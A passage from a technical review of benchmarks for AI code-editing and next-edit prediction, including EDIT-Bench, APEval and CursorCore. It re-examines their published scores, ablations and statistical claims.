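| Speed up code | "optimize the computation by better batching the latter part" | A request to speed up the search-ranking algorithm BM25 "by avoiding frequency calculations" (CanItEdit) |

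The annotators usually name the function or algorithm to change. The users refer to things they can see on the screen, such as "the latter part", and the model has to find them. The users' requests also vary far more in length. They average 238 characters with a standard deviation of 738, because some are one word and others are long error messages.

The files are larger than those in purpose-written tests. A typical file has about 4,500 tokens, while the median highlighted region has 138.

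### How the models scored

Chi and colleagues tested 40 models, allowing one attempt per problem. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 64.8%, and no other model reached 60%. The models did best at fixing bugs, averaging 52.2%, compared with 44.6% for speeding up code and 39.6% for adding features. The 44.6% average is rough because only 8% of the benchmark, or about nine distinct problems, involves speeding up code.

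Models had to return the entire file even when the edit concerned only a few lines, which probably lowered some of their scores. GPT-5 scored 49.3%, below the smaller GPT-5 mini at 54.1%, and Chi and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's failures came from faulty indentation. An editor that required only the changed lines would give models fewer chances to make such mistakes.

Chi and colleagues also labelled a problem as hard if 20 or fewer of the 40 models solved it. The instructions for hard problems were just over a fifth as long as in the benchmark as a whole, and the highlighted code was slightly longer. This fits CanItEdit's finding that short instructions lower scores, but it is weaker evidence because the short and long requests are for different edits. Pasted error messages are long, and bug fixes were the easiest kind of problem, so part of the difference in length may come from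 the kind of request.

### The highlighted region and the cursor

Chi and colleagues ran an ablation on seven models from different families to find out how much the user's selection helps. Each model received the instruction and the file alone, then with the highlighted region added, then with the cursor position as well. The figures are the percentage of the 540 tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Instruction and file | With highlighted region | With region and cursor |
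|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 56.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

Highlighting raised the scores of five models and lowered those of two, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Gemini's gain amounts to two tasks. Chi and colleagues call highlighting crucial to performance, but if it had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of seven would still go up about 23% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting, because the prompt with the highlighted region told the model to change only that region, while the prompt without it had no such restriction. A user who highlights one function may need a matching change elsewhere,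 and the restriction would then count against the model.

Adding the cursor position raised two scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. The largest change was GLM-4.6's fall from 56.5% to 44.8%, a loss of 63 tasks. The prompt gives the cursor position as a line and column number, but the code in the prompt has no line numbers, so the model has to count lines to find it. This may partly explain why the cursor helped so little. An editor could put a marker in the code at the cursor instead.

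### 540 tasks, but about 108 problems

The five language versions of a problem share the same code logic and ask for the same edit. A model that can't solve the Spanish version will probably fail the Polish one too, so 540 tasks carry less information than 540 separate problems would. If ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same problem, the effective number of problems is

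n = 540 / (1 + 4ρ)

The value of n is 540 if the versions are independent (ρ = 0) and 108 if they always agree (ρ = 1). Nobody has published ρ for EDIT-Bench, but a value of 0.8 would make n about 129.

The difference is large enough to affect the ranking. A score of 64.8% has a 95% margin of error of ±4 points with 540 independent problems and ±9 points with 108. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than these margins suggest, but it requires their results on each problem. In the ablation, a change of 3.7 points equals about four distinct problems.

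The translated problems help show which models have trouble with other languages. On the leaderboard that Chi and colleagues maintain, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B solved 53.7% of the 108 original problems but 40.0% of the full set, while Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell by less than two percentage points. The original set is the better guide to editing ability.

The claim that only one model exceeds 60% depends on the problem set. On the 108 original problems, five models on the leaderboard score above 60%. Claude 4 Sonnet ranks first with 72 problems solved, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks second with 69.

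### Correlations with other tests

Chi and colleagues also compared EDIT-Bench with three other rankings: Aider Polyglot, SWE-bench, and the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For each pair they report a correlation r across the models that appear in both, and a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two rankings were unrelated. The standard calculation needs only r and the number of models n:

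t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The p-value then follows from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

| Compared with | Models | r | Reported p | Recomputed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot Arena | 30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The SWE-bench figure is right, but the other two are inconsistent. With 30 models, a p-value of 0.01 would need a correlation of about 0.46. There must be a mistake in the correlations, the numbers of models or the p-values. If the correlations and numbers of models are correct, none of the three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

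The weak correlations may mean that real requests test something other benchmarks don't, as Chi and colleagues infer, but the data can't establish this. For Aider Polyglot, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. For comparison, Cassano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between CanItEdit and the HumanEvalPack task of writing functions from a description.

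### Results from 2026

The version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 545 problems, and three of the 40 models it tests score above 60%. In January 2026, the leaderboard still used the 540 tasks. It listed 44 models, none newer than autumn 2025, with Claude 4 Sonnet still in first place. These scores are therefore of little use for judging the models that programmers use now.

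*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher score, 68.6%. In its system, one GPT-4.1 agent plans the edit, a second makes it, and a third runs the tests. If a test fails, the editing agent receives a summary with the expected and actual values and tries again, up to three times.

The tests in this loop also determine the score, so SAFEdit's 68.6% isn't comparable with Claude 4 Sonnet's 64.8%, which came from a single attempt without feedback. SAFEdit solved 51.2% on its first attempt. A fairer comparison is with the single-agent system that Tarshish and colleagues built on the same model with the same access to the tests. It reached 60.0%, so dividing the work among agents may have helped, though the 8.6-point gap corresponds to about eight distinct problems.

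Tarshish and colleagues used only 445 of the 540 tasks. They removed 40 because of faulty tests, missing dependencies or results that changed between runs, which suggests that about 7% of the benchmark has technical defects, at least in their set-up. They removed another 55 because the versions with and without the highlighted region and cursor were identical, which means the ablation by Chi and colleagues changed nothing in those tasks.

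They tested two systems in five languages, with and without the highlighted region, and highlighting didn't raise the score in any of the ten comparisons. The score went down in four and stayed the same in six. The systems might have been able to work out where to make the change from test feedback, which would make highlighting less useful.

### What developers leave out

EDIT-Bench shows that real requests are short, but it doesn't identify which missing details cause an edit to fail. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied this question at Google, where developers use a tool called Transform Code. A developer selects code, types a request, usually of 15 words or fewer, and accepts or rejects the proposed edit.

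The logs cover four weeks in early 2025. After rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing the code themselves (33.5% of cases) or sent another request (24.3%). About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous one word for word, and one developer sent the same request up to 13 times. Those who changed the wording usually changed little. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better request against the chance that it will work.

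To find out what the failed requests lacked, the researchers needed to know what each developer had wanted. Some developers had submitted their own corrected version. For others, Nam and colleagues took requests that the developer had repeated word for word and looked at the same code 30 minutes later, assuming the developer had finished the change by then. They checked these cases by hand and discarded those with unrelated edits. A language model then compared the request, the failed edit and the desired edit, and the researchers sorted the gaps in 72 requests into five kinds, with up to two kinds per request.

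- **Specific details, such as a name, value or type (28 requests).** "fill result vector" didn't give the type of the vector.
- **How to make the change (28).** A developer who asked to "simplify this" wanted a loop turned into a more compact Python form, but the tool produced shorter code that behaved differently.
- **The goal (12).** "make it simpler" didn't make clear which behaviour had to stay the same.
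- **Background about the codebase (11).** A request to add a library assumed that the tool knew where the library was.
- **Where to make the change, or how much to change (6).** "surround values with #" didn't say that it applied to every function call in the selected lines.

Location is probably rare in this list because the developer had already selected the code. A next-edit suggestion has no such selection. The counts don't show how often ordinary requests lack these details, because they cover failed requests at one company and exclude very large edits, simple renaming and documentation-only requests.

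Better wording would not have fixed every request. When a language model was shown the desired edits and rewrote the 72 requests, Transform Code produced an equivalent edit for 43. Some of the remaining edits were hard to describe briefly, such as adding dozens of imports with no clear pattern, and in some cases the tool's new edit was better than the developer's.

Nam and colleagues then built AutoPrompter, which rewrites a request using the original wording, the surrounding code and the edit that the developer rejected, but not the desired edit. On 33 other failed requests, it led to a correct edit in 9 (27%). The success rate rose only to 37% when AutoPrompter could also see the desired edit, so it had already achieved most of what rewording could with this tool. The code therefore contained enough evidence to fill some of the gaps in the requests, as it did in CanItEdit's noughts-and-crosses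 problem.

AutoPrompter wrote several versions of each request. Choosing the version whose edit differed most from the rejected edit worked best, giving 27%, compared with 17% for choosing the version AutoPrompter rated most likely to succeed. A rejection is therefore useful evidence of intent, but neither CanItEdit nor EDIT-Bench records rejections. AutoPrompter also didn't receive the developer's earlier edits, though a missing name or type may appear in an edit made a minute before.

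## Staged programming sessions: APEval and the four combinations of history, code and instruction

APEval (short for Assist Programming Eval) includes the record of earlier edits, which HumanEval, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench all leave out. Jiang and colleagues released it in October 2024 together with CursorCore, a family of models they had trained to use edit history. Its items are unfinished or faulty versions of HumanEval functions. Each comes with one of four combinations of sources: current code alone (C), history and code (H, C), code and instruction (C, U), or all three (H, C, U). People wrote the code and its history, and unit tests check the answers. But each combination has only 41 items, too few to support some of Jiang and colleagues' conclusions.

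### From a programming session to a test item

Jiang and colleagues recruited programmers with different amounts of experience. They told each one what a HumanEval function should do and recorded the screen while the programmer wrote it. The programmer could message an AI assistant while writing.

The team then turned the recordings into test items, each capturing a session at one moment. Earlier versions of the code become the history, the code on the screen becomes the current code, and the message to the assistant, if there is one, becomes the instruction. The model has to return the revised function straight away, and unit tests check it. The Python items use HumanEval's original tests and the extra ones from EvalPlus. The score is pass@1.

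Each history is a short series of snapshots, 2.8 on average and at most 10, with about 22 lines in total. The current code averages 8.4 lines and the instruction about 200 characters. Everything happens within one function, so a model never has to connect an edit in one file with code in another, or find the relevant edits among an hour of unrelated ones.

The paper gives two different accounts of how the items got their combinations. According to the main text, the team randomly assigned each HumanEval problem to a combination, and people then wrote the function and instructions to suit. According to the appendix, the team let the programmers work naturally and found that some combinations hardly ever arose for some problems. People wrote the easiest functions in a few lines, without revising them or asking for help. For problems involving an unfamiliar library or algorithm, they relied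 on the assistant. Jiang and colleagues decided that telling people to "always consult the AI" would make the sessions unrealistic. Instead, the team made the four groups roughly equal by recording more sessions for the smaller groups and discarding some from the larger ones.

The appendix is more detailed and gives reasons, so it is probably closer to what happened. The difference affects how to read the scores. Random assignment would make the four groups about equally difficult on average. If the groups came from natural sessions, the problems that people had to revise several times would tend to have a history, and those problems are likely to be harder.

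### Recovering a purpose from deleted code

Jiang and colleagues publish two simplified examples of their items. One is based on `has_close_elements`. The programmer has forgotten to take the absolute value of the difference and hasn't finished the function. The code below is an illustration that fits their description:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, t):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
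        for b in numbers[i + 1:]:
            if a - b < t:
```

The model has to notice the mistake, correct the last line and write the rest. HumanEval's completion tasks never require both repair and completion. A completion model can only add text at the end, so it would have to work around the faulty comparison, for example with a second check inside the first. The function's name still shows its purpose, so a good model needs no history here.

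In the other example, the programmer is replacing incorrect code with a corrected version. The only evidence of what the function is supposed to do is in the code the programmer has deleted.

Jiang and colleagues work through a similar case, with all three sources, to illustrate their input format:

1. The programmer writes a line that adds one to the count of a character.
2. They put that line in a function, inside a loop over the characters of `s`.
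3. They shorten the addition.
4. They delete the body of the function, which leaves only `def function(s):`.
5. They tell the assistant, "Implement it concisely."

After the third step, the function looked like this:

```python
def function(s):
    for c in s:
        frequency[c] += 1
```

Nobody could tell what to write from the current code alone, because `function` and `s` could mean almost anything. The instruction doesn't help by itself either, because "it" refers to code that is no longer on the screen. The deleted loop shows that the function should count characters. Pasting the loop back would cause a crash because it never creates `frequency`, so the model has to infer what the programmer intended. The expected answer builds the table of counts in one line, with an entry for each different character in `s`, and returns it.

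Even in this case, a unit test couldn't show that a model had used all three sources. A longer version with a loop would also pass a test that checks the counts, so a model could ignore the word "concisely" and still pass. A model that received the history and the empty function could pass without any instruction. It would have to guess that the programmer wants the counts returned, because the deleted code never returned anything.

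An item can include a history without depending on it this heavily. If the function still has a descriptive name, a model may be able to complete it from the current code alone. APEval's histories are new, but its functions come from HumanEval, so a model may also complete one from memory.

### The published scores

The table shows the percentage of items that each of the selected models solved under HumanEval's original tests. Each CursorCore model's name includes the model it was built from (DS for DeepSeek-Coder, Yi for Yi-Coder and QW2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder) and its size in billions of parameters.

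| Model | C | H, C | C, U | H, C, U | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 61.0 | 75.6 | 56.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 73.2 | 53.7 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 78.0 | 48.8 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.9 | 56.1 | 73.2 | 48.8 | 61.0 |
| CursorCore-QW2.5-7B | 65.9 | 41.5 | 65.9 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| CursorCore-Yi-9B | 53.7 | 46.3 | 75.6 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
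| CursorCore-DS-6.7B | 68.3 | 41.5 | 68.3 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| CursorCore-QW2.5-1.5B | 46.3 | 48.8 | 65.9 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.1 | 36.6 | 78.0 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.0 | 46.3 | 75.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct share first place, with 107 of the 164 items each. Under the extra EvalPlus tests they solved 102 and 101.

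APEval uses the same functions as HumanEval but was harder for these models. Jiang and colleagues report that Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct both scored above 90% on HumanEval but only 61.0% and 62.2% on APEval. The partly written code, the missing descriptions and the unfamiliar prompt format may all have contributed to the lower scores.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them. They also had to answer immediately, while many current models reason first. When Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to write out its reasoning, its score rose slightly, but the reasoning was often longer than the code. Because programmers expect suggestions quickly, Jiang and colleagues left the reasoning out of CursorCore.

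### A claim about history that rests on two items

Jiang and colleagues write that GPT-4o uses history "far more effectively than any other model". It scored 61.0% in the H, C column, and the next best models, Mistral Large and the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, each scored 56.1%. The column has 41 items, so GPT-4o solved 25 and the other two solved 23 each.

The standard error of a score p on n items is

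√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 41) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points for GPT-4o. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 46% to 76%, which includes the scores of many other models in the comparison.

Comparing two models on the same items can be more precise, but it doesn't support the claim here. In the most favourable case, GPT-4o solved everything that Mistral Large solved and two more items. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and two tosses match half the time. GPT-4o would need a lead of at least six items, or 14.6 points, to bring that probability below 5%.

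The rest of the data doesn't support a large difference either. Across both groups with a history, GPT-4o solved 48 of 82 items and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 45. With the extra tests, they solved 45 and 44.

CursorCore's lead over models of similar size is based on all 164 items, so it is somewhat more reliable. Among models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, the best CursorCore model solved 82 items and the best competitor 65. Among those with about 6 to 9 billion, the counts were 91 and 84. If two models get different results on 40 items, the standard error of the difference is √40, or about six items. Chance alone would then rarely produce a lead of 17 but could easily produce a lead of seven.

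The published results also contain some errors. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It, models from different companies, have identical scores in every column, under both the original and the extra tests, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. In two other places, a model solved more items under the extra tests than under the original ones, which should be impossible if an answer has to pass both sets. These errors involve weak models and don't affect the top of the ranking, but an error of one or two items there would be enough to change it.

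### Why history appears to lower the scores

GPT-4o solved 75.6% of the items with code and an instruction, but only 56.1% of the items that also had a history. Taken at face value, adding the history lowered its score by almost 20 points. Most of the stronger models show a similar drop.

But the columns contain different problems, so the gap reflects both the value of the history and the difficulty of the items. If the account in the appendix is right, the items with a history come largely from problems that people had to revise. A model might benefit greatly from the history and still score lower on these items. Measuring that benefit would require testing the same items with and without their histories.

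The weakest models' results confirm that the groups differ in more than the information supplied. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the 41 items with code alone and only one of those with code and an instruction. It solved six in each group with a history. A model this weak is unlikely to be making clever inferences from past edits. Some items with a history may start from almost finished code, or the history may contain a version the model can copy. Running the tests on the unchanged current code and on the last version in each history would show how many items a model could pass without making its own edit.

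Jiang and colleagues ran one experiment that varied the history of the same items. They limited the model to a window of the most recent edits, and the scores barely changed. They conclude that a shortened history can save computing time with little effect on scores. But the histories average 2.8 snapshots, so even a small window leaves most of them intact. The result also doesn't show that the model used the edits that remained.

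### Removing the instruction from the same problems

Jiang and colleagues have much better evidence about the effect of the instruction, from older benchmarks. They ran the CursorCore models on HumanEval, HumanEvalFix and CanItEdit in two ways: with the code and the instruction, and with only the code, as if the programmer had paused and waited for a suggestion. The problems are the same both times, so this is an ablation of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of problems CursorCore-QW2.5-7B solved.

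| Benchmark | Code and instruction | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| HumanEvalFix | 41.5 | 27.4 |
| CanItEdit, detailed instructions | 57.1 | 5.7 |

On HumanEval, the instruction only tells the model to complete the function, which the docstring already describes, so removing the instruction made no difference. On HumanEvalFix, the instruction reveals that the function has a bug. Without it, the model has to determine whether anything is wrong. On CanItEdit, the instruction describes the change to make, and without it the model solved only 6 of the 105 problems.

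How much an instruction helps therefore depends on how much of the programmer's intent the code already shows. The same is probably true of edit history, and an average over items that need the history and items that don't would hide the difference.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the smallest DeepSeek-based CursorCore model on APEval with and without the cursor position or selected region, and found little difference. They suggest that a model can easily find the right place in APEval's short functions and that location may matter more in long files. EDIT-Bench supports this only weakly, since highlighting the relevant code barely helped even in its far longer files.

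### One worked example for the untrained models

CursorCore's input has a labelled place for each source, and Jiang and colleagues trained the models on tens of thousands of examples in that form. The other models had to learn the task from a few-shot prompt containing only one worked example.

The example is a three-line program that adds two numbers. In the history, the variables are `a`, `b` and `c`. In the current code, the programmer has renamed the first one `i`. The instruction is to change the variable names, and the answer uses `i`, `j` and `k` throughout.

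This example is a poor guide to much of APEval because it includes an instruction and only changes finished code. Half the items have no instruction, and many require the model to complete a function. A model could follow the example closely by tidying the variable names in a half-written function and leaving it unfinished.

Some models do seem to have misinterpreted the task. GPT-4o mini tied for the best result on items with code and an instruction, at 78.0%, but solved only 17.1% of those with code alone. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 87.2% of HumanEval in the same paper but only 22.0% of APEval's code-only items. The base version of that model, which had no instruction training, solved 56.1% of the same 41 items. They can't have been too hard for a model of that size, so the instruction-trained version probably didn't treat them as functions to finish.

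This affects the comparison between CursorCore-QW2.5-7B, which solved 91 items in all, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which solved 76. CursorCore solved 18 more of the items with code alone, but three fewer across the other three groups combined.

A company that builds an editor would train its model on its own input format, so CursorCore's advantage is real in a product, but it doesn't show that the model is better at inferring intent. The comparison would be fairer with several worked examples, including some without an instruction, or with a sentence telling the model to continue the programmer's work.

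### Training data built around the same four combinations

Jiang and colleagues created CursorCore's training data with a method called Programming-Instruct. It starts from a series of versions of a program and randomly picks one as the current code. It then randomly chooses one of APEval's four combinations. If the combination includes history, the method uses the earlier versions, and if it includes an instruction, a language model writes one. If there is no instruction, a language model judges which later changes an assistant could reasonably have predicted, which excludes, for example, a licence notice that the programmer added without warning.

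Some of the program versions come from commits, and others from repeated submissions to programming contest sites. The rest, called AI Programmer, come from language models that played a novice, an ordinary programmer and an expert writing a given piece of code, making and correcting mistakes. The human annotators did something similar for APEval. Of the three sources, AI Programmer data gave the best APEval scores, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how well it fits the benchmark's format.

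They also used APEval to choose the training mixture. They trained a small model on various combinations of data, compared the APEval scores, and left out the commits and contest submissions in languages other than Python because these slightly lowered the score. Choosing the data this way probably inflated their APEval results, though the effect may be modest because they made the choice with one small model and applied it to all six. They also removed training data that overlapped with test problems.

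If the training taught the models to use edit history, the gains should be largest on the items that include it. The next table compares each CursorCore model with the instruction-trained version of the same base model. The figures are counts of solved items, calculated from the published percentages.

| Base model | With history: CursorCore | With history: instruction-trained | No history: CursorCore | No history: instruction-trained |
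|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27 | 30 | 37 | 32 |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B | 29 | 13 | 47 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 36 | 20 | 46 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 32 | 31 | 56 | 52 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 37 | 31 | 53 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 37 | 36 | 54 | 40 |
| Total out of 492 | 198 | 161 | 293 | 235 |

The CursorCore models solved 37 more of the items with an edit history and 58 more of those without one. Most of the gain on items with a history came from the two small models based on Yi-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The training clearly helped on APEval overall, but the results don't show that it particularly improved how the models use past edits. The results don't rule out such an improvement either, because the misunderstood code-only items inflate the gain on items without a history.

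The same doubt applies to a separate test of edit prediction. Jiang and colleagues tested the smallest DeepSeek-based model on Zeta, a set of examples from the code-editor company Zed. It scored 45.5%, compared with 42.4% for the instruction-trained version. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 14 correct answers out of 33.

### The other five languages

Jiang and colleagues translated the 164 Python items by hand into C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Rust, for a total of 984. Like EDIT-Bench's translated requests, the versions of an item are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.8, the 984 items would provide about as much information as 197 independent ones.

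Results on the translations mostly follow the Python pattern. Across the six languages, CursorCore-QW2.5-7B averaged 52.7%, and the best similarly sized model outside the CursorCore family averaged 48.1%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct again did badly when given only the code, scoring 16.7%, so its trouble with those items isn't limited to Python.

Scores differ considerably between languages. CursorCore-QW2.5-7B solved 63.4% of the Java items, 55.5% of the Python items and 44.5% of the Rust items. Its high Java score is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had restricted its data largely to Python. One possible reason is that a Java function declares the types of its inputs and result. A half-written Java function declared to return true or false therefore reveals more of its purpose than the same function in Python, where types are optional.

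### Whole files, diffs and replacements

In APEval's main results, every model returns the complete revised code. Jiang and colleagues also tested three shorter formats. The table shows what a model would write in each format to make the earlier `total` function round its result to cents. Only the last of the function's three lines changes.

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Whole file | All three lines, with the last one changed |
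| Unified diff | A header with line numbers, the old last line marked with a minus and the new one with a plus |
| Location and change | The position of the lines to replace, then the new last line |
| Search and replace | The old last line, a separator and the new last line |

Jiang and colleagues trained the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model on AI Programmer data in each edit format and tested it on APEval. The whole-file format scored highest, followed by search and replace, location and change, and finally unified diff. The edit format can therefore affect a model's score on the same items.

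The whole-file format also used the most tokens, and the location-and-change format used the fewest. The search-and-replace and unified diff formats saved surprisingly few, because when an edit changes most of a short function, both have to include the old code as well as the new.

Jiang and colleagues connect the results with other research in which models do better when they produce longer answers. That fits the ranking of three of the formats, but the unified diff was both long and inaccurate. Its line numbers may have contributed, because language models often miscount lines. For the location-and-change format, the researchers added line numbers to the code so that the model could read them instead of counting.

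The whole-file format may lose its advantage on longer code. APEval's current code averages 8.4 lines, so a model can rewrite it quickly and has few chances to damage lines it should leave unchanged. The much longer files in EDIT-Bench give a model more chances to do such damage, as GPT-5's indentation errors showed. Larger models may also handle diffs better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in this experiment.

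## Predicting the next edit: tests mined from commits and edit logs

Tests of next-edit suggestions take their edits from real projects and usually give no instruction, whereas APEval's histories stay within one short function and half of its items include an instruction. The assistant receives the recent edits (H) and the current code (C), and must predict where the next change goes and what it is. Most of these tests come from commits, the saved sets of changes in a version-control system like Git. Commits are plentiful, but they don't show the order in which the programmer made the edits. A few tests come from logs that code editors recorded while people worked.

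The chance of getting the whole edit right is the product of two others:

P(place and content | H, C) = P(place | H, C) × P(content | place, H, C)

For the renamed parameter in `total`, the first factor is the chance that the assistant chooses the last line, and the second is the chance that it then writes `tax_rate` there. Many tests supply the place and measure only the second factor, so their scores are higher than an assistant would get if it also had to find the place.

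### From edit patterns to language models

Early work looked for recurring sequences of edits. *Overwatch* (Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues, 2022) recorded 12 professional developers working on C# code in Visual Studio. In one common sequence, a developer adds a property to a class, then a matching parameter to the constructor, then a line that assigns one to the other. A program that has learned this pattern can suggest the second step after the first. On sessions recorded six months later, 78.38% of the suggestions matched some later version of the file. To reach that precision, Zhang and colleagues discarded the less reliable patterns, and with them nearly two thirds of the correct suggestions. They also judged almost half of the 135 remaining patterns to be noise or too fine-grained to be useful.

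Fixed patterns cannot produce text they don't already contain. In *GrACE*, Gupta, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) instead gave a language model the recent edits. In their main example, a developer changes `Exception` to `SerializationException` on line 250 of a file, then moves to the imports at the top. Codex proposed importing two unrelated libraries when it received only the current code, but chose the right library when it also received the edit. The current code already contained the new name, so the history mainly helped by pointing to it.

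Gupta and colleagues also ran an ablation that most later work omits, testing models with and without the earlier edits. Adding those edits raised Codex's score by 17 percentage points on the Overwatch data and by 30 on C3PO, an older set of C# edits. A much smaller model, trained for the task, gained 7 to 10 points. All these tests gave the model the location of the edit to predict.

*Coeditor* (Wei, Durrett and Dillig, 2023) uses commits from 1,650 Python projects. Its model reproduced 60.4% of edits exactly in a simplified task with one edit to predict. In a longer test, a program simulated the user by accepting the correct parts of each suggestion, making some of the missing edits itself and requesting another suggestion. The model supplied 46.7% of the changed lines in this test.

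The choice of earlier edits also affects accuracy. *CoEdPilot* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to select the edits most relevant to the next change and another to write the change. Exact match on JavaScript was 41.83% with selected edits and 18.87% with edits chosen at random. An assistant that includes the last few edits regardless of relevance may lose much of the benefit of edit history.

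### A benchmark of 210 commits

Lu and colleagues released their benchmark of 210 edits, Next Edit Prediction, in August 2025. They call a run of consecutive changed lines an edit chunk, and kept only commits that met four conditions:

- The commit has at least two chunks, so that at least one can serve as history.
- No chunk is longer than five lines.
- All the chunks lie within 80 lines of each other.
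- The edits only add code.

Taken literally, the last condition would exclude any edit that replaces a line, such as the renamed parameter. But the paper's own examples replace lines, so the condition may exclude only edits that delete code without adding any.

Commits often contain unrelated changes, such as a new version number and a new contact address. For their training data, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether the last edit followed logically from the earlier ones. Of 154,019 commits, 3,955 met the four conditions, and 3,211 of those (about 2% of the total) also passed this check. For the benchmark, they applied the same conditions to popular projects that were not in the training data, then picked 30 commits by hand in each of seven languages.

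The model receives the original code, the edits so far and the current code, and writes the next version. The table shows the percentage of the 210 tasks that each selected model got right under each scoring rule.

| Model | Exact match | Partial match | Position match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.7 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
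| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 65.7 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.1 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned | 51.4 | 52.4 | 73.8 | 61.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B, fine-tuned | 43.8 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 51.0 |

By exact match, the best model is an open Qwen model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on their own data. It reproduced 108 edits, compared with 98 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By partial match, Claude does better, with answers that contain the programmer's edit in 144 tasks, compared with 110 for Qwen. The fine-tuned model had learned to follow the benchmark's convention of making one edit and stopping, while Claude often made more. Some programmers might prefer the additional edits, so the ranking depends partly on that convention. With 210 tasks, these scores have a margin of error of up to seven percentage points either way.

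Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the right place to edit in 134 tasks but gave an exact match in only 36. Lu and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that finding where to edit and writing the edit are separate skills. Extra edits account for part of this gap, since Haiku's partial match is 43.3%.

Every task in the benchmark calls for an edit, so it cannot measure abstention, which Lu and colleagues list as future work. They also report no scores without the edit history. Some of the edits may be predictable from the current code alone, as a missing import would be, and the published results don't show how many.

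### Edit logs from a company's editor

Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, records edits in its own editor, so its logs preserve their order. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained on these logs, in which one model predicts the location of the next edit and another writes the edit. The developer presses Tab once to jump to that location and again to accept the change.

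The logs need cleaning too, because a developer may finish one task and start an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each edit followed from the earlier ones. Edits that did became "modify" examples. For the rest, they kept the example but changed the correct answer to no edit, so the models would also learn when not to suggest a change.

The test set has 1,000 samples in each of four languages (Java, Python, TypeScript and TypeScript with React), half of them "modify" and half "preserve". The samples come from open-source and company projects. The paper doesn't explain how the team obtained edit logs for the open-source projects, which normally publish only commits.

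| Model | Right place | No jump when none needed | Exact match | No edit when none needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 75.6 | 81.6 | 27.7 | 86.3 |
| Claude 4 | 67.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.6 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 36.6 |

NES is a small model trained from Qwen3-4B. Its lead over Claude 4 is modest where an edit was needed and very large where none was. Claude 4, which had no training on these examples, nearly always suggested an edit. A test with only "modify" cases would have missed most of the difference.

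The edit-writing model receives the correct place as input, so the 27.7% measures only how often it reproduces the edit once the place is known. If finding the place and reproducing the edit were independent, the full system would do both about 21% of the time (0.756 × 0.277).

Chen and colleagues trained the models in two stages, and the second stage made them more likely to act. The place model improved from 72.6% to 75.6% on "modify" cases but fell from 89.4% to 81.6% on "preserve" cases. The researchers accepted the loss because they thought developers more often need a jump than no suggestion.

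They also varied how many past edits the models received. For writing edits, exact match was 19.9% with at most one past edit, 24.6% with three and between 20.9% and 22.8% with five to nine. The peak at three comes mostly from TypeScript with React. Across the other three languages, three and seven edits give nearly the same average. For both Java and Python, every figure is the same with five edits as with nine, which suggests a copying error. No model ran without history, so the experiment doesn't show how much the history contributed.

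### Exact match and acceptance

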